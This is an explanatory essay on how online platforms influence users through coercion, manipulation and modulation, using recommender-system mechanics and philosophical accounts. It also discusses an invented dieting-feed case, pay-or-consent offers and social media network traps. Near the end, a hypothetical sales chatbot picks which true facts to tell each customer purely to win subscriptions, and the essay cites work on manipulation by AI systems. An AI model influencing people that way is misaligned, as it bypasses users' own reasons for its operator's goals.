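# Modulation, coercion and manipulation: how to tell what kind of influence a platform has over its users

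## What platforms can change, and the example used throughout

An online platform can influence its users through coercion, manipulation or modulation. Coercion gets someone to do something by leaving them no acceptable alternative, usually through a threat. Manipulation misuses or bypasses a person's deliberation. Modulation continually adjusts what a person encounters, based on their own behaviour and on rules they do not control, and so changes how likely they are to act in particular ways next. Coercion and manipulation are old subjects in moral philosophy, while modulation comes from social theory. A given practice may fit more than one of the three, or none.

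Plenty of influence fits none of them. A passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle in the road influences the driver, and nobody minds. The philosopher Michael Klenk borrows this case from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), and argues that what matters is how someone influences you. The passenger's warning is persuasion, which is open influence that offers reasons the person can weigh. A nudge predictably alters behaviour by changing how options appear, without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level so that customers choose it more often.

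Autonomy is the capacity to run one's life by desires and reasons that one accepts as one's own. Philosophers often explain it through second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. For example, someone may want to keep scrolling and also wish they didn't want to. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, treats agreement between the two levels as one part of authenticity, which is closely related to autonomy. *Beyond possessive agency*, a paper on British and European platform law, objects to treating agency as something each person owns, because on TikTok and YouTube it arises between the user's actions and the recommender's. If so, the user's choice is harder to separate from what the app did than the ordinary definition suggests. Even so, people still distinguish the habits they endorse from the ones they would like to drop.

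### How a feed is made

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees. It has far more items than anyone could look at, so it works in stages. Brown, following an earlier technical account, lists four. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. Ranking gives each of those a score, and re-ranking adjusts the list, for instance so that one creator doesn't fill it. On X, formerly Twitter, the candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts from everyone else that a similarity search picks out, according to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code.

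The ranking system uses a model trained on past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger on each candidate post, among other actions. X's model predicts fifteen such actions. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. On X, blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

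An invented case shows what the weights do. Suppose a video app uses only two predictions, that the user will finish a video and that she will share it, and scores each video like this, with P for probability:

score = P(finish) + 4 × P(share)

| Video | P(finish) | P(share) | Score with share weight 4 | Score with share weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

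Video B comes first when the share weight is 4 and video A comes first when it is 1, with the order flipping at 2.5. The user and the videos are the same in both columns.

Real platforms can weight some actions far more heavily than others. Twitter published some of its weights in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, took the accompanying notes at face value in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* and reported that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75. *Baseline and Incremental*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026), explains that Instagram tunes its weights through automated experiments on live traffic, measured against a few main company metrics. A new term in the formula can go live within hours.

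For a week, the same engineers compared users whose ranking took account of how likely they were to share a post outside Instagram with users whose ranking ignored it. The first group made 59% more of these shares, from a low base, and opened the app about 0.09% more often. So changing a ranking formula can have a large effect on one narrow behaviour and very little effect on how often people open the app.

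All these predicted actions are forms of engagement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses "engagement" for any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to increase measured use, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. A company may care about revenue or whether its users are content, but it has no good way to trace either back to one decision about one video, whereas it can record a click or a pause immediately. The choice of measure also has consequences. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because the site had filled up with clickbait thumbnails.

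The user's reactions then become new training data, creating a feedback loop. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026), in *STRIPED Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms*, compare the result to a grocery store that rearranges itself around each shopper, so that the candy aisle grows longer when they linger in it. The primer was written for judges with money from a trial lawyers' endowment, which is a reason for caution about its claims of harm, but its account of the loop matches what the companies publish.

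However, how long someone lingers on a post is a poor guide to what they want. Brown imagines a viewer who stops on a video for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it and want more, found it eye-catching but think such videos a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because her spouse was talking to her. A system that has only the twelve seconds cannot tell these cases apart, and Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. This seems slightly too strong, because some platforms also take explicit requests into account, though these are much rarer than pauses. X predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested". Chen and colleagues report that Instagram added a term for predicted taps on a "See more" button, which users tap to ask for similar posts, even though this reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

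Narayanan thinks that ranking models mostly work by finding patterns in behavioural records, not by applying psychological insight about what hooks people, and that psychologists at these companies help to design interfaces. The models do not predict individuals' behaviour very well. His essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The models' power shows only across very many posts and people.

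### The levers a platform holds

Feeds differ because their designers optimise for different things. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) compares five platforms on four such choices: whether to favour active commenting or passive watching, how narrowly to fit items to the individual, how much unfamiliar material to mix in, and how strongly to prefer recent posts. People tend to cut intense experiences short, so a platform that maximises watching time, such as YouTube, leans towards calmer material.

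Besides ranking, platforms can change the interface, including its defaults, the settings that apply unless someone changes them. Interface features such as autoplay and infinite scroll remove the points at which a person might have stopped. Platforms can also send notifications, which, unlike ranking and layout, can reach people who have put the phone down.

Platforms can also change prices and access, meaning what they charge for, whom they admit and when. Twitter's 2023 code, for example, favoured the posts of paying subscribers. The gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold depending on the user and the tweet, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*.

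In August 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed to change several levers in a settlement with 52 American attorneys general over alleged harms to teenagers. It admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will restrict teenagers' late-night access. Users under 18 also get a default limit of two hours a day, which they cannot lift by themselves (ABC7 New York, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). From December, American teenagers on Instagram can choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, in order of posting (Hutchinson, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, 2026). Parents who supervise an account can make that feed the default. The two-hour limit is a default for whoever can lift it but a restriction on access for the teenager, so it matters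 whose options a lever changes.

The last thing a platform can change is the text its chatbot produces. Costello and colleagues separate content, which users and advertisers upload, from design, which is how the platform arranges it. A chatbot doesn't fit that division, because the company's own system composes the sentences and can tailor them to what the user has just written. While a feed can show a user someone else's argument, a chatbot can generate the argument and respond to the user's objections. This brings it much closer to persuasion in the strict sense, but also creates ways to abuse persuasion that a feed doesn't have.

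### The dieting-video example

The following case is invented. A user of a video app sees 200 videos a day, 10 of them about dieting. She lingers on these, and over six weeks the app's ranking system raises the number of dieting videos to 40 a day, without anyone at the company choosing this for her.

Two hundred videos a day is plausible, since at twenty seconds each they take a little over an hour. Dieting videos go from 5% of what she sees to 20%. If the rise is steady, she sees about 1,050 of them over the six weeks, compared with 420 at the original rate.

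The scoring formula above is enough to produce this, even with the share weight fixed at 4. Suppose every video has a 0.01 chance of being shared. At first, the model estimates a 0.40 chance that she will finish a typical dieting video, for a score of 0.44, and a 0.50 chance that she will finish a typical cooking video, for a score of 0.54. Cooking videos usually rank higher. Once the data include her lingering on dieting videos, the model's estimate for them rises to 0.55 and their score to 0.59, so they usually rank above cooking videos. She then sees more of them and has more occasions to linger.

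People at the company chose to reward finished videos and not to cap how much of one subject a person gets, but nobody decided that this woman should see more about dieting. Klenk describes such influence as non-accidental because the system's function of maximising engagement explains it, even though no one intended the particular result.

The case deliberately leaves her situation open. She may be trying to lose weight and welcome the advice. She may be recovering from an eating disorder, or she may find the videos appalling but be unable to look away. The right verdict might differ across these three situations even though the app's records could be identical.

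Something like this happens on TikTok. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews a study in which users donated their data, covering more than a million videos. Users with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, but TikTok was much more likely to show them such videos. According to the review, this suggests a feedback loop driven by passive signals such as watch time, and merely not "liking" the videos probably wouldn't do much to stop it. Experiments find short-term drops in body satisfaction after exposure, but few studies have followed people for long, and it remains unclear whether sustained use of TikTok makes eating disorders worse.

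### Describing the practice before naming it

Knowing that a system is manipulative tells us something about how it works and about its moral standing. Klenk makes this point in reply to some philosophers who doubt that the labels matter if we can already say exactly what a recommender did to someone and what harm followed. Because the label implies this much, we should not start by applying it to the dieting feed. Doing so would partly condemn the feed and assume facts about the user's deliberation that nobody has checked.

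A description that can support a verdict must include what the platform changed, what data drove the change, and what the operator tuned the system to increase. It must also include how the person was affected and over what period, what she could have done about it, and who could have designed the system differently. In the invented case, the platform changed its ranking based on the user's pauses, and the operator tuned the system to increase the number of videos finished and shared. Her daily videos rose from 10 to 40 in six weeks. The example does not yet establish whether she had any workable way to reverse this.

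The test for coercion comes first because it requires only a look at the options the person has left. The test for manipulation comes next and requires evidence about how she was deliberating, which is harder to get. Testing for modulation requires observing the loop over time. A practice can meet more than one test, so the overlaps are covered before any final classification. The next questions are whether the system's objective rewards changing its users, and what experiments have measured in feeds and in personalised persuasion. Moral judgement depends on those answers, so it follows them. The law comes last because statutes define their own terms, and may cover practices that philosophers would not call coercive or manipulative, or leave out some that they would.

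## Testing for coercion: are acceptable options gone?

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He proposed conditions that must all hold for one party to coerce another, and that together are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six, slightly simplified:

1. The coercer aims to keep the target from doing something.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to the target.
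3. The claim is that if the target does it, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to the target than not doing it.
4. The target finds the claim credible.
5. The target does not do it.
6. Part of the target's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

Suppose a video platform warns a cookery teacher that it will close her account if she advertises her classes on a rival site. The platform wants the advertising to stop and tells her so. Losing the account would cost her more than the advertising brings in, and she believes the warning, so she takes the advertisements down to keep the account. All six conditions hold. If she had taken them down only because her classes were full, the sixth condition would not hold, and the platform would not have coerced her even though it got what it wanted.

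On this analysis, a creator who defies the warning has not been coerced either. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* reports that most theorists agree that coercion requires the victim to comply, but that many drop this requirement when the question is how someone tries to control others, rather than whether a victim's consent is still valid or the victim is still to blame. Dropping it seems right for judging a platform's policy, because a warning sent to a million creators is the same warning whether most of them comply or few do.

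### Worse off than what?

Nozick's third condition describes ordinary trade as well as robbery. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money. Philosophers therefore separate threats, which propose to make the target worse off if she refuses, from offers, which do not. To tell them apart, they compare the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, here the situation she would otherwise be in. A passer-by normally keeps both her purse and her health, so the robber's proposal puts her below the baseline. A customer normally gets no free holiday, so going without one leaves her at the baseline.

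This stops working when people disagree about what is normal. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does some task. That is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave has a right to. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the target prefers. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought that preferences should then settle every case, but that would count far too much as coercion. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them.

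Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book set the standard for later work, used a moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to make the target worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial. Whether she has a reasonable choice also depends on what is demanded, since a threatened beating may leave her no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, while she could still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

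On this moralised account, it is hard to count legitimate force as coercion. In Kiener's example, a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer wrongs nobody, yet most people would say that he justifiably coerces the gunman. The same difficulty arises whenever a platform enforces a reasonable rule.

For the philosopher Allen Wood, people are coerced when they have no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) adopt this formulation in *Online Manipulation* and apply it to a car dealer who threatens to fire sales staff unless they work longer hours. Someone with other job prospects may have an acceptable alternative, while a colleague without them may have none, so the same threat can coerce one and not the other. Whether the colleague could find other work is partly a question of fact, so coercion isn't simply a matter of feeling.

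Wood's question is usually easier to start with, because an investigator can find out what a user earns, whom she knows on the platform and which other services could replace it. To apply Wertheimer's baseline, the investigator must judge what the platform owes her. That judgment still matters when deciding whether the platform has threatened her or merely declined to give her something.

### How a coerced person reasons

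A threat works only on someone who understands it. A robbery victim has to know what the robber wants and what will happen if she refuses, and then act on that knowledge. Susser and colleagues conclude that coercion takes away choice but not the capacity for conscious decision-making. The victim can later explain why she handed over her purse, whereas someone who has been manipulated often can't give the real explanation, because the influence interfered with how she made up her mind.

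Harry Frankfurt disagreed, holding that a coercive threat must arouse a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not she thinks giving in is reasonable. Few philosophers have followed him. Terror can disrupt thought, but someone who calmly works out that she has no better option and gives in still seems clearly coerced.

One way to test for coercion on a platform is to ask the user what she thought would happen if she refused. She may have been coerced if she can name a penalty and say who would impose it. If she cannot name a penalty and is puzzled by her own behaviour, the test for manipulation is more likely to fit.

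### When an account is someone's income

Account suspension is the clearest place to look for coercion by a platform. Suppose the cookery teacher earns nine-tenths of her income through her account and has two months' savings. She would lose her living if the account were closed, so a suspension warning could leave her with no acceptable alternative to complying. A hobbyist with the same number of followers could ignore the same warning, because losing the account would only be a disappointment.

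The content of the demand matters too. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with one who demands sex under the same threat. Suppose the platform threatens to close the teacher's account unless she stops selling fake kitchen knives. She has no right to an account for selling fakes, so on Wertheimer's view the platform does not coerce her. On a non-moralised view, the platform does coerce her, but with good justification. If it threatens to close her account unless she withdraws a truthful complaint to a regulator, both views point to coercion.

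The case is harder when the platform rarely enforces the rule. The teacher may have broken a rule on background music, as half the creators on the site have, and the platform may raise it only when she complains. Enforcing the rule would be legitimate on its own, but some moralised accounts treat such a proposal like blackmail because the penalty has no proper connection with the demand. To tell whether the platform singled her out, an investigator would need to compare how it treated others who broke the same rule.

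Suspending the teacher without demanding anything may be unfair and ruinous, but it does not get the teacher to do anything. It could still frighten other creators into obedience if the platform lets them know what would get them suspended too.

A workable appeal can give a threatened user another option. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's commitment to accessible complaint systems for EU users of Facebook and Instagram. How much this helps the teacher depends on speed, since she has two months' savings and would run out of money during a six-month appeal.

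### Pay or consent

Under a "pay or consent" offer, a platform asks users either to buy a subscription or to let it use their data for personalised advertising. Meta introduced such an offer for Facebook and Instagram in the European Union in November 2023, at about €10 a month on the web. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms. It found that Meta had not offered users an otherwise equivalent service that used less of their personal data. Meta disputed this. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose between fully personalised advertising and advertising based on less data, starting in January 2026.

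The Commission did not need to show coercion to reach its finding, and legal definitions of coercion and undue influence differ from the philosophical ones. The original offer illustrates the philosophical baseline problem. Users who had paid nothing now had to pay if they refused personalised advertising, so they were worse off than before. But that doesn't prove they were threatened. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before even though he has only made them a poorer offer.

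Meta's defenders can say the same about a subscription. Critics can reply that privacy is unlike the merchant's goods, because people already have a right to refuse tracking and Meta was charging them to exercise it. If that is correct, a user who refuses to pay ends up below the moral baseline. If people have no right to use Facebook untracked and free of charge, the proposal was an offer, though perhaps an exploitative one. The philosophical dispute is therefore largely about how far a right to privacy extends.

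A threat coerces only if it leaves no acceptable alternative. Many users could afford €10 a month or could leave the platform, but both options may be unacceptable for a poor user whose housing association posts its notices only on Facebook. A free version with advertising that is less personalised weakens the charge of coercion considerably, provided that users can find it and it works as well as the other versions.

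### Leaving alone and leaving together

Leaving a platform is often hard because everyone else stays. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a model in which some people join early for visibility and status. Others dislike the platform but eventually join because the social disadvantages of staying away have become too great. The article compares this to a party that people attend only because others are going.

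Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect in online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Students knew the researchers might make some of them a real offer, based on a randomly drawn payment and their answers, so exaggerating could cost them money.

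Second, the researchers asked how much money students would need to deactivate if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Third, they asked whether students would want payment for a deactivation covering all participating students, themselves included, or would give up money to make it happen. The researchers said they would carry out this collective deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

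| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others have also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows together give a rough price for being left out. If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to the average user, one where everyone uses TikTok is worth −$24, and being the only one to leave is worth $55 less, or −$79. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use something they would prefer didn't exist.

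The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, where being the only non-user should matter little, and students clearly valued having the apps exist. This makes a general dislike of technology an unlikely explanation. However, the size of the trap is uncertain. Respondents thought the collective Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, although those who thought a collective deactivation more likely valued the platform's existence even less. And in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), only 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would prefer a world without it, far below the 60% in the table. Part of the gap may be because losing TikTok on one campus for four weeks is different from living in a world without it.

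For most of these students, the trap is a coordination problem and a real loss of welfare, but not coercion. Nobody in it makes a threat. The other students use TikTok for their own reasons, and they do not owe it to a classmate to stay off. Kiener notes that almost all theorists say coercion must come from a person or group, not from mere circumstances. An average of $55 for four weeks is also just under $2 a day, and someone who would leave for that probably has an acceptable alternative, even if she dislikes it.

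Averages can hide people for whom leaving would be much worse, and the existence of rival apps does not show that they can leave easily. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a proposed American ban forced everyone off TikTok than if only they left. An app that would serve a whole group well may therefore be of little use to the first member who switches to it.

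Operators can also make the trap worse on purpose. In their 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life without its product less pleasant. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X blocks full threads. (Some of the team founded a company that helps groups spend time off social media, so they have an interest in the problem.) This brings the case closer to one described by the philosopher David Zimmerman, in which an employer on an island offers starvation wages while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman held that even an offer coerces when the person making it is blocking something better. Hidden comments are a much smaller obstacle, but an operator that stopped users from taking their contacts or customers elsewhere would resemble the employer more closely. Subscriptions that are hard to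 cancel raise a related problem, which belongs with the cases that fit more than one category.

### Can hiding an option coerce someone?

Recommenders and search engines determine which options most users will ever see. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that when a user relies on such a system for her options, it could be said to exert coercive power by hiding some of them to serve its own objectives. They start from Wood's definition, under which coercion narrows someone's acceptable choices to one. By that definition, a system that controls the list of choices seems able to coerce without sending the user any message.

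The strongest reply is that the user doesn't know what the system has hidden. Someone who happily stays in a room without realising that another person has locked the door isn't free to leave. But nobody has coerced her into staying, because the lock plays no part in her decision. Likewise, a tenant who never sees the cheapest flats in her search results takes an expensive one because it looks like the best available, not to avoid a penalty. Carroll and colleagues themselves write elsewhere in the paper that people who are aware of an influence and do not assent to it are being coerced, which would exclude most hidden results. Secretly hiding options looks more like a candidate for manipulation.

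The definition also requires that the user have only one acceptable choice left. Every ranking system hides nearly everything, so leaving things out can't be enough to count as coercion. If the tenant still sees thirty decent flats, she has lost something, perhaps a lot of money, but she has not run out of acceptable options.

The suggestion is more plausible when the affected person knows about the hiding and has nowhere else to go. Suppose a booking site that supplies most of a small hotel's guests tells the owner to cut his prices or disappear from the first page of results. He understands the demand and may be unable to refuse it. His case fits the philosopher Joan McGregor's account well. She argues that coercion in a market requires that the weaker party depend on the stronger, that the stronger party can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious harm, and that the stronger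 party takes advantage of this. The same ranking system can thus coerce the hotel owner while only misleading his guests, so it is easy to miss the coercion by looking only at the guests.

### The dieting videos

The dieting feed is not coercion. The app demands nothing of the woman and doesn't penalise her for skipping a dieting video, searching for something else or closing the app. Even if the videos appal her and she keeps watching, she still has acceptable alternatives, including the cooking videos she used to see more often.

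The case is harder if she is recovering from an eating disorder and cannot look away. Susser and colleagues discuss friends who parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. If he truly cannot resist, they say, his friends have coerced him with an irresistible incentive. By that reasoning the app might coerce her too, but this stretches the word too far, because she still has acceptable options. The other videos are still there and she would gladly choose them, but she has lost the ability to do so. Her case may well be more serious than many cases of coercion, but an investigator who calls every strong pull coercion will look for a threat when the evidence needed concerns her attention and judgement.

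Being able to close the app doesn't guarantee that she has an acceptable alternative. Suppose her recovery group meets only there, and she can't join the meetings without opening the feed. If she closed the app, she would lose the support she needs to resist the videos. If the operator doesn't know about the group and demands nothing, she is dependent on the app but not coerced, though philosophers who worry about domination object to such dependence even when nobody exploits it. If the operator learned how much the meetings mattered to her and made access to them conditional on watching the feed, she would face a demand backed by a loss she could not reasonably accept.

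## Testing for manipulation: is the user's deliberation misused?

If something has gone wrong for the woman who cannot look away from dieting videos, the problem is in how she decides what to watch. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Few philosophers would object to that as a starting point, but they disagree about what the perversion consists of. The disagreement matters in practice because a recommender system can count as manipulative on one account but not on another.

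Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Two newer accounts were designed with software in mind, and they don't assume a scheming manipulator, which the older accounts mostly do.

### Influence that stays hidden

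One way to get around someone's deliberation is to influence her without her noticing. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without her conscious awareness, or in a way that keeps her from becoming aware by undermining assumptions she can usually rely on. The manipulator must also intend the influence to be hidden.

Suppose your friends know that you worry about your weight and that you plan to spend the evening drinking. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. This was the better decision by your own standards, yet you would feel manipulated if you learned why the articles were there. On this account, someone can manipulate you into doing what you ought to do anyway.

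The best online example comes from a 2017 Australian newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document. According to the newspaper, the document described how to detect when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and how advertisers could use the platform to reach them at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer the feature for targeting advertisements. If the newspaper was right, an advertiser could have acted on a teenager's weakness without her knowing that she had revealed it or that the advertisement was timed to it.

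Strictly, hiddenness is the only necessary condition for manipulation. Exploiting a weakness is the usual means, and targeting an individual makes the manipulation worse. But Susser and colleagues add that manipulation is a "success concept". Like deceiving someone, and unlike lying, it happens only if it works. To prove it, an investigator would have to find a user whose decisions were affected, and the effect of a feed on one user's decisions is very hard to trace. Susser and colleagues therefore turn to "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An investigator can judge those from the design and from what the company knew.

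Cass Sunstein objected that it is unclear what has to be hidden for an influence to count as manipulation. A government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that the smoker doesn't need to know the psychology. She correctly assumes that health officials want to put her off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to get smokers to switch to alcohol, her assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

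This reply makes the test usable, but it also makes the result depend on what users assume. Suppose a video app shows people what they will fail to stop watching. A user who thinks it shows her what she will enjoy is mistaken, while one who thinks it is designed to take up her time is roughly right. The same feed's influence could therefore be hidden from a twelve-year-old and fairly open to her older brother.

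### Influence in plain sight

*Manipulation*, Sunstein's 2025 book, opens with test cases, including one about a father who wants his adult child to visit. The father mentions all the years he spent raising the child, which were not always fun, and wonders aloud how long he has left. The child can see what he wants and how he is trying to get it. Nagging and peer pressure are just as open, and people commonly call all three manipulative.

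Nagging can be manipulative even though a teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting it. This counts against the view of some philosophers that manipulators must hide their intention.

Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They argue that if the child cannot resist the guilt, the father has coerced him, and if the child can resist but gives in, he has acted on a bad reason. Neither half of this argument is convincing. Calling irresistible guilt coercion stretches the word too far, as it did with the martinis. In the second half, they concede most of their critics' point, since deliberately getting someone to act on a bad reason is close to what several rival accounts mean by manipulation.

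Uber drivers who tried to log off could receive a notice that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Drivers can see that the notice is meant to keep them on the road, but it still works because people care about reaching targets, even arbitrary ones. Under a strict hiddenness test, the notice would count as manipulation only if drivers didn't realise that nothing special happens at $330.

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, adds a worry about responsibility. If an influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to notice, and the manipulators can carry on. This is a reason for regulators not to rely on that definition alone, though it doesn't prove the definition false.

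### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

A test that counts influence as manipulation only if it bypasses reason is too strict. Subliminal advertising would meet it if it worked as well as its reputation suggests, since a message that flashed past would make you buy a drink without thinking about it. But guilt and flattery work through the target's thinking, so the test would miss most ordinary manipulation. Loosening it to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, such as dressing up for a job interview.

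To fix this problem, Massimo Renzo proposed in 2025 that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning and intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that accounts of this kind still have to specify which reasons count. A user who gives up an hour's sleep for funny videos had a reason to watch them and a reason to sleep, and it is not obvious who decides which was better.

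Trickery accounts treat influence as manipulative if it gives the target a faulty state of mind. Their best example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to move them away from it. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. The ideal for attention is the most useful for judging feeds, because a feed could contain only true videos and still fill someone's attention with a subject that deserves little of it.

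Theorists who define manipulation as trickery disagree about whether the manipulator must recognise the error he leads someone into, or whether the error alone is enough. A man who sincerely recommends a useless slimming tea manipulates nobody by the first standard, but he may by the second. Only the second standard is much help with a ranking model, because the model has no beliefs about what deserves attention.

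Nagging is the standard counterexample, because a nagging teenager need not deceive anyone. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure easily cover it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor hasn't persuaded him, but hasn't coerced him either, because he could have refused. An app that threatens to reset a learner's 200-day streak to zero applies roughly this kind of pressure. However, Iago manipulates Othello mostly without pressing him to do anything, and most writers who defend pressure accounts claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

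Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to unite the two families. On his "Mistake Account", manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty state of mind, and in pressure it is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as when the patient thinks he should refuse the drug and takes it anyway. Noggle concedes in his encyclopedia entry that the claim about akrasia may not convince everyone. A parent who buys the phone on the fifth day, having decided that peace is worth the price, seems to have made no mistake, yet the nagging looks just as manipulative.

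Even so, the Mistake Account suits engagement optimisation well. People often say they watch more than they think they should, which is the kind of mistake the account describes. An investigator can also use the Mistake Account to work out what to ask the user.

Others doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. The central idea is operating a person like a mechanism. The features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation. An influence is more clearly manipulative the more of these features it has and the stronger they are. This account is probably truer to how people use the word than the neat definitions, but it is the least useful in borderline cases, where most disputes about platforms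 arise.

Sunstein earlier defined an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. If tricking a kidnapper is justified, the trick presumably engages his reflection sufficiently and so would not be manipulation, yet Sunstein says it is. In the 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover all manipulation and promises two different accounts. He also separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong. He proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. His first test case is a feed in which AI learns what each user will click on, and to which some teenagers seem to become addicted.

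### Indifference to the user's reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method rather than by what happens in the target. He sets two conditions. The influencer must be aiming for some effect, which rules out accidents, and must not have chosen the method in order to reveal reasons to the target.

Neither condition requires a human intention, since a function is enough. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature, Klenk's main example, is to keep people watching. When it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video is likely to keep her watching, regardless of whether it gives her any reason to watch.

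Klenk's view also covers manipulation by good arguments. He borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician argues rationally only because she has found that rational argument wins votes. Her arguments may be sound, and her audience may understand them perfectly. Klenk still counts this as manipulating the audience, because she would have used lies or music if those had worked better.

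This applies directly to personalised persuasion. Imagine a chatbot that sells diet plans and has learned which true facts get which customers to subscribe. It deceives nobody, and a customer who knows it is a sales tool can see its purpose. Susser and colleagues and trickery theorists would have trouble objecting to it. Klenk would call it manipulative because it selects each fact for its effect on sales. Many people will feel that a customer who heard only true and relevant facts has little to complain about, but she did not hear the true facts that would have put her off.

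The main problem with the indifference view is that it counts too much as manipulation. Klenk's *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, which first set out the view, classes as manipulative both a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed and a school board that rearranges a canteen so that pupils eat better. But the mother is openly offering the boy a reason. A comedian also picks her jokes because they get laughs, without considering whether they show the audience a reason to laugh, and it would be odd to accuse her of manipulation. Klenk accepts that the view needs more work to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

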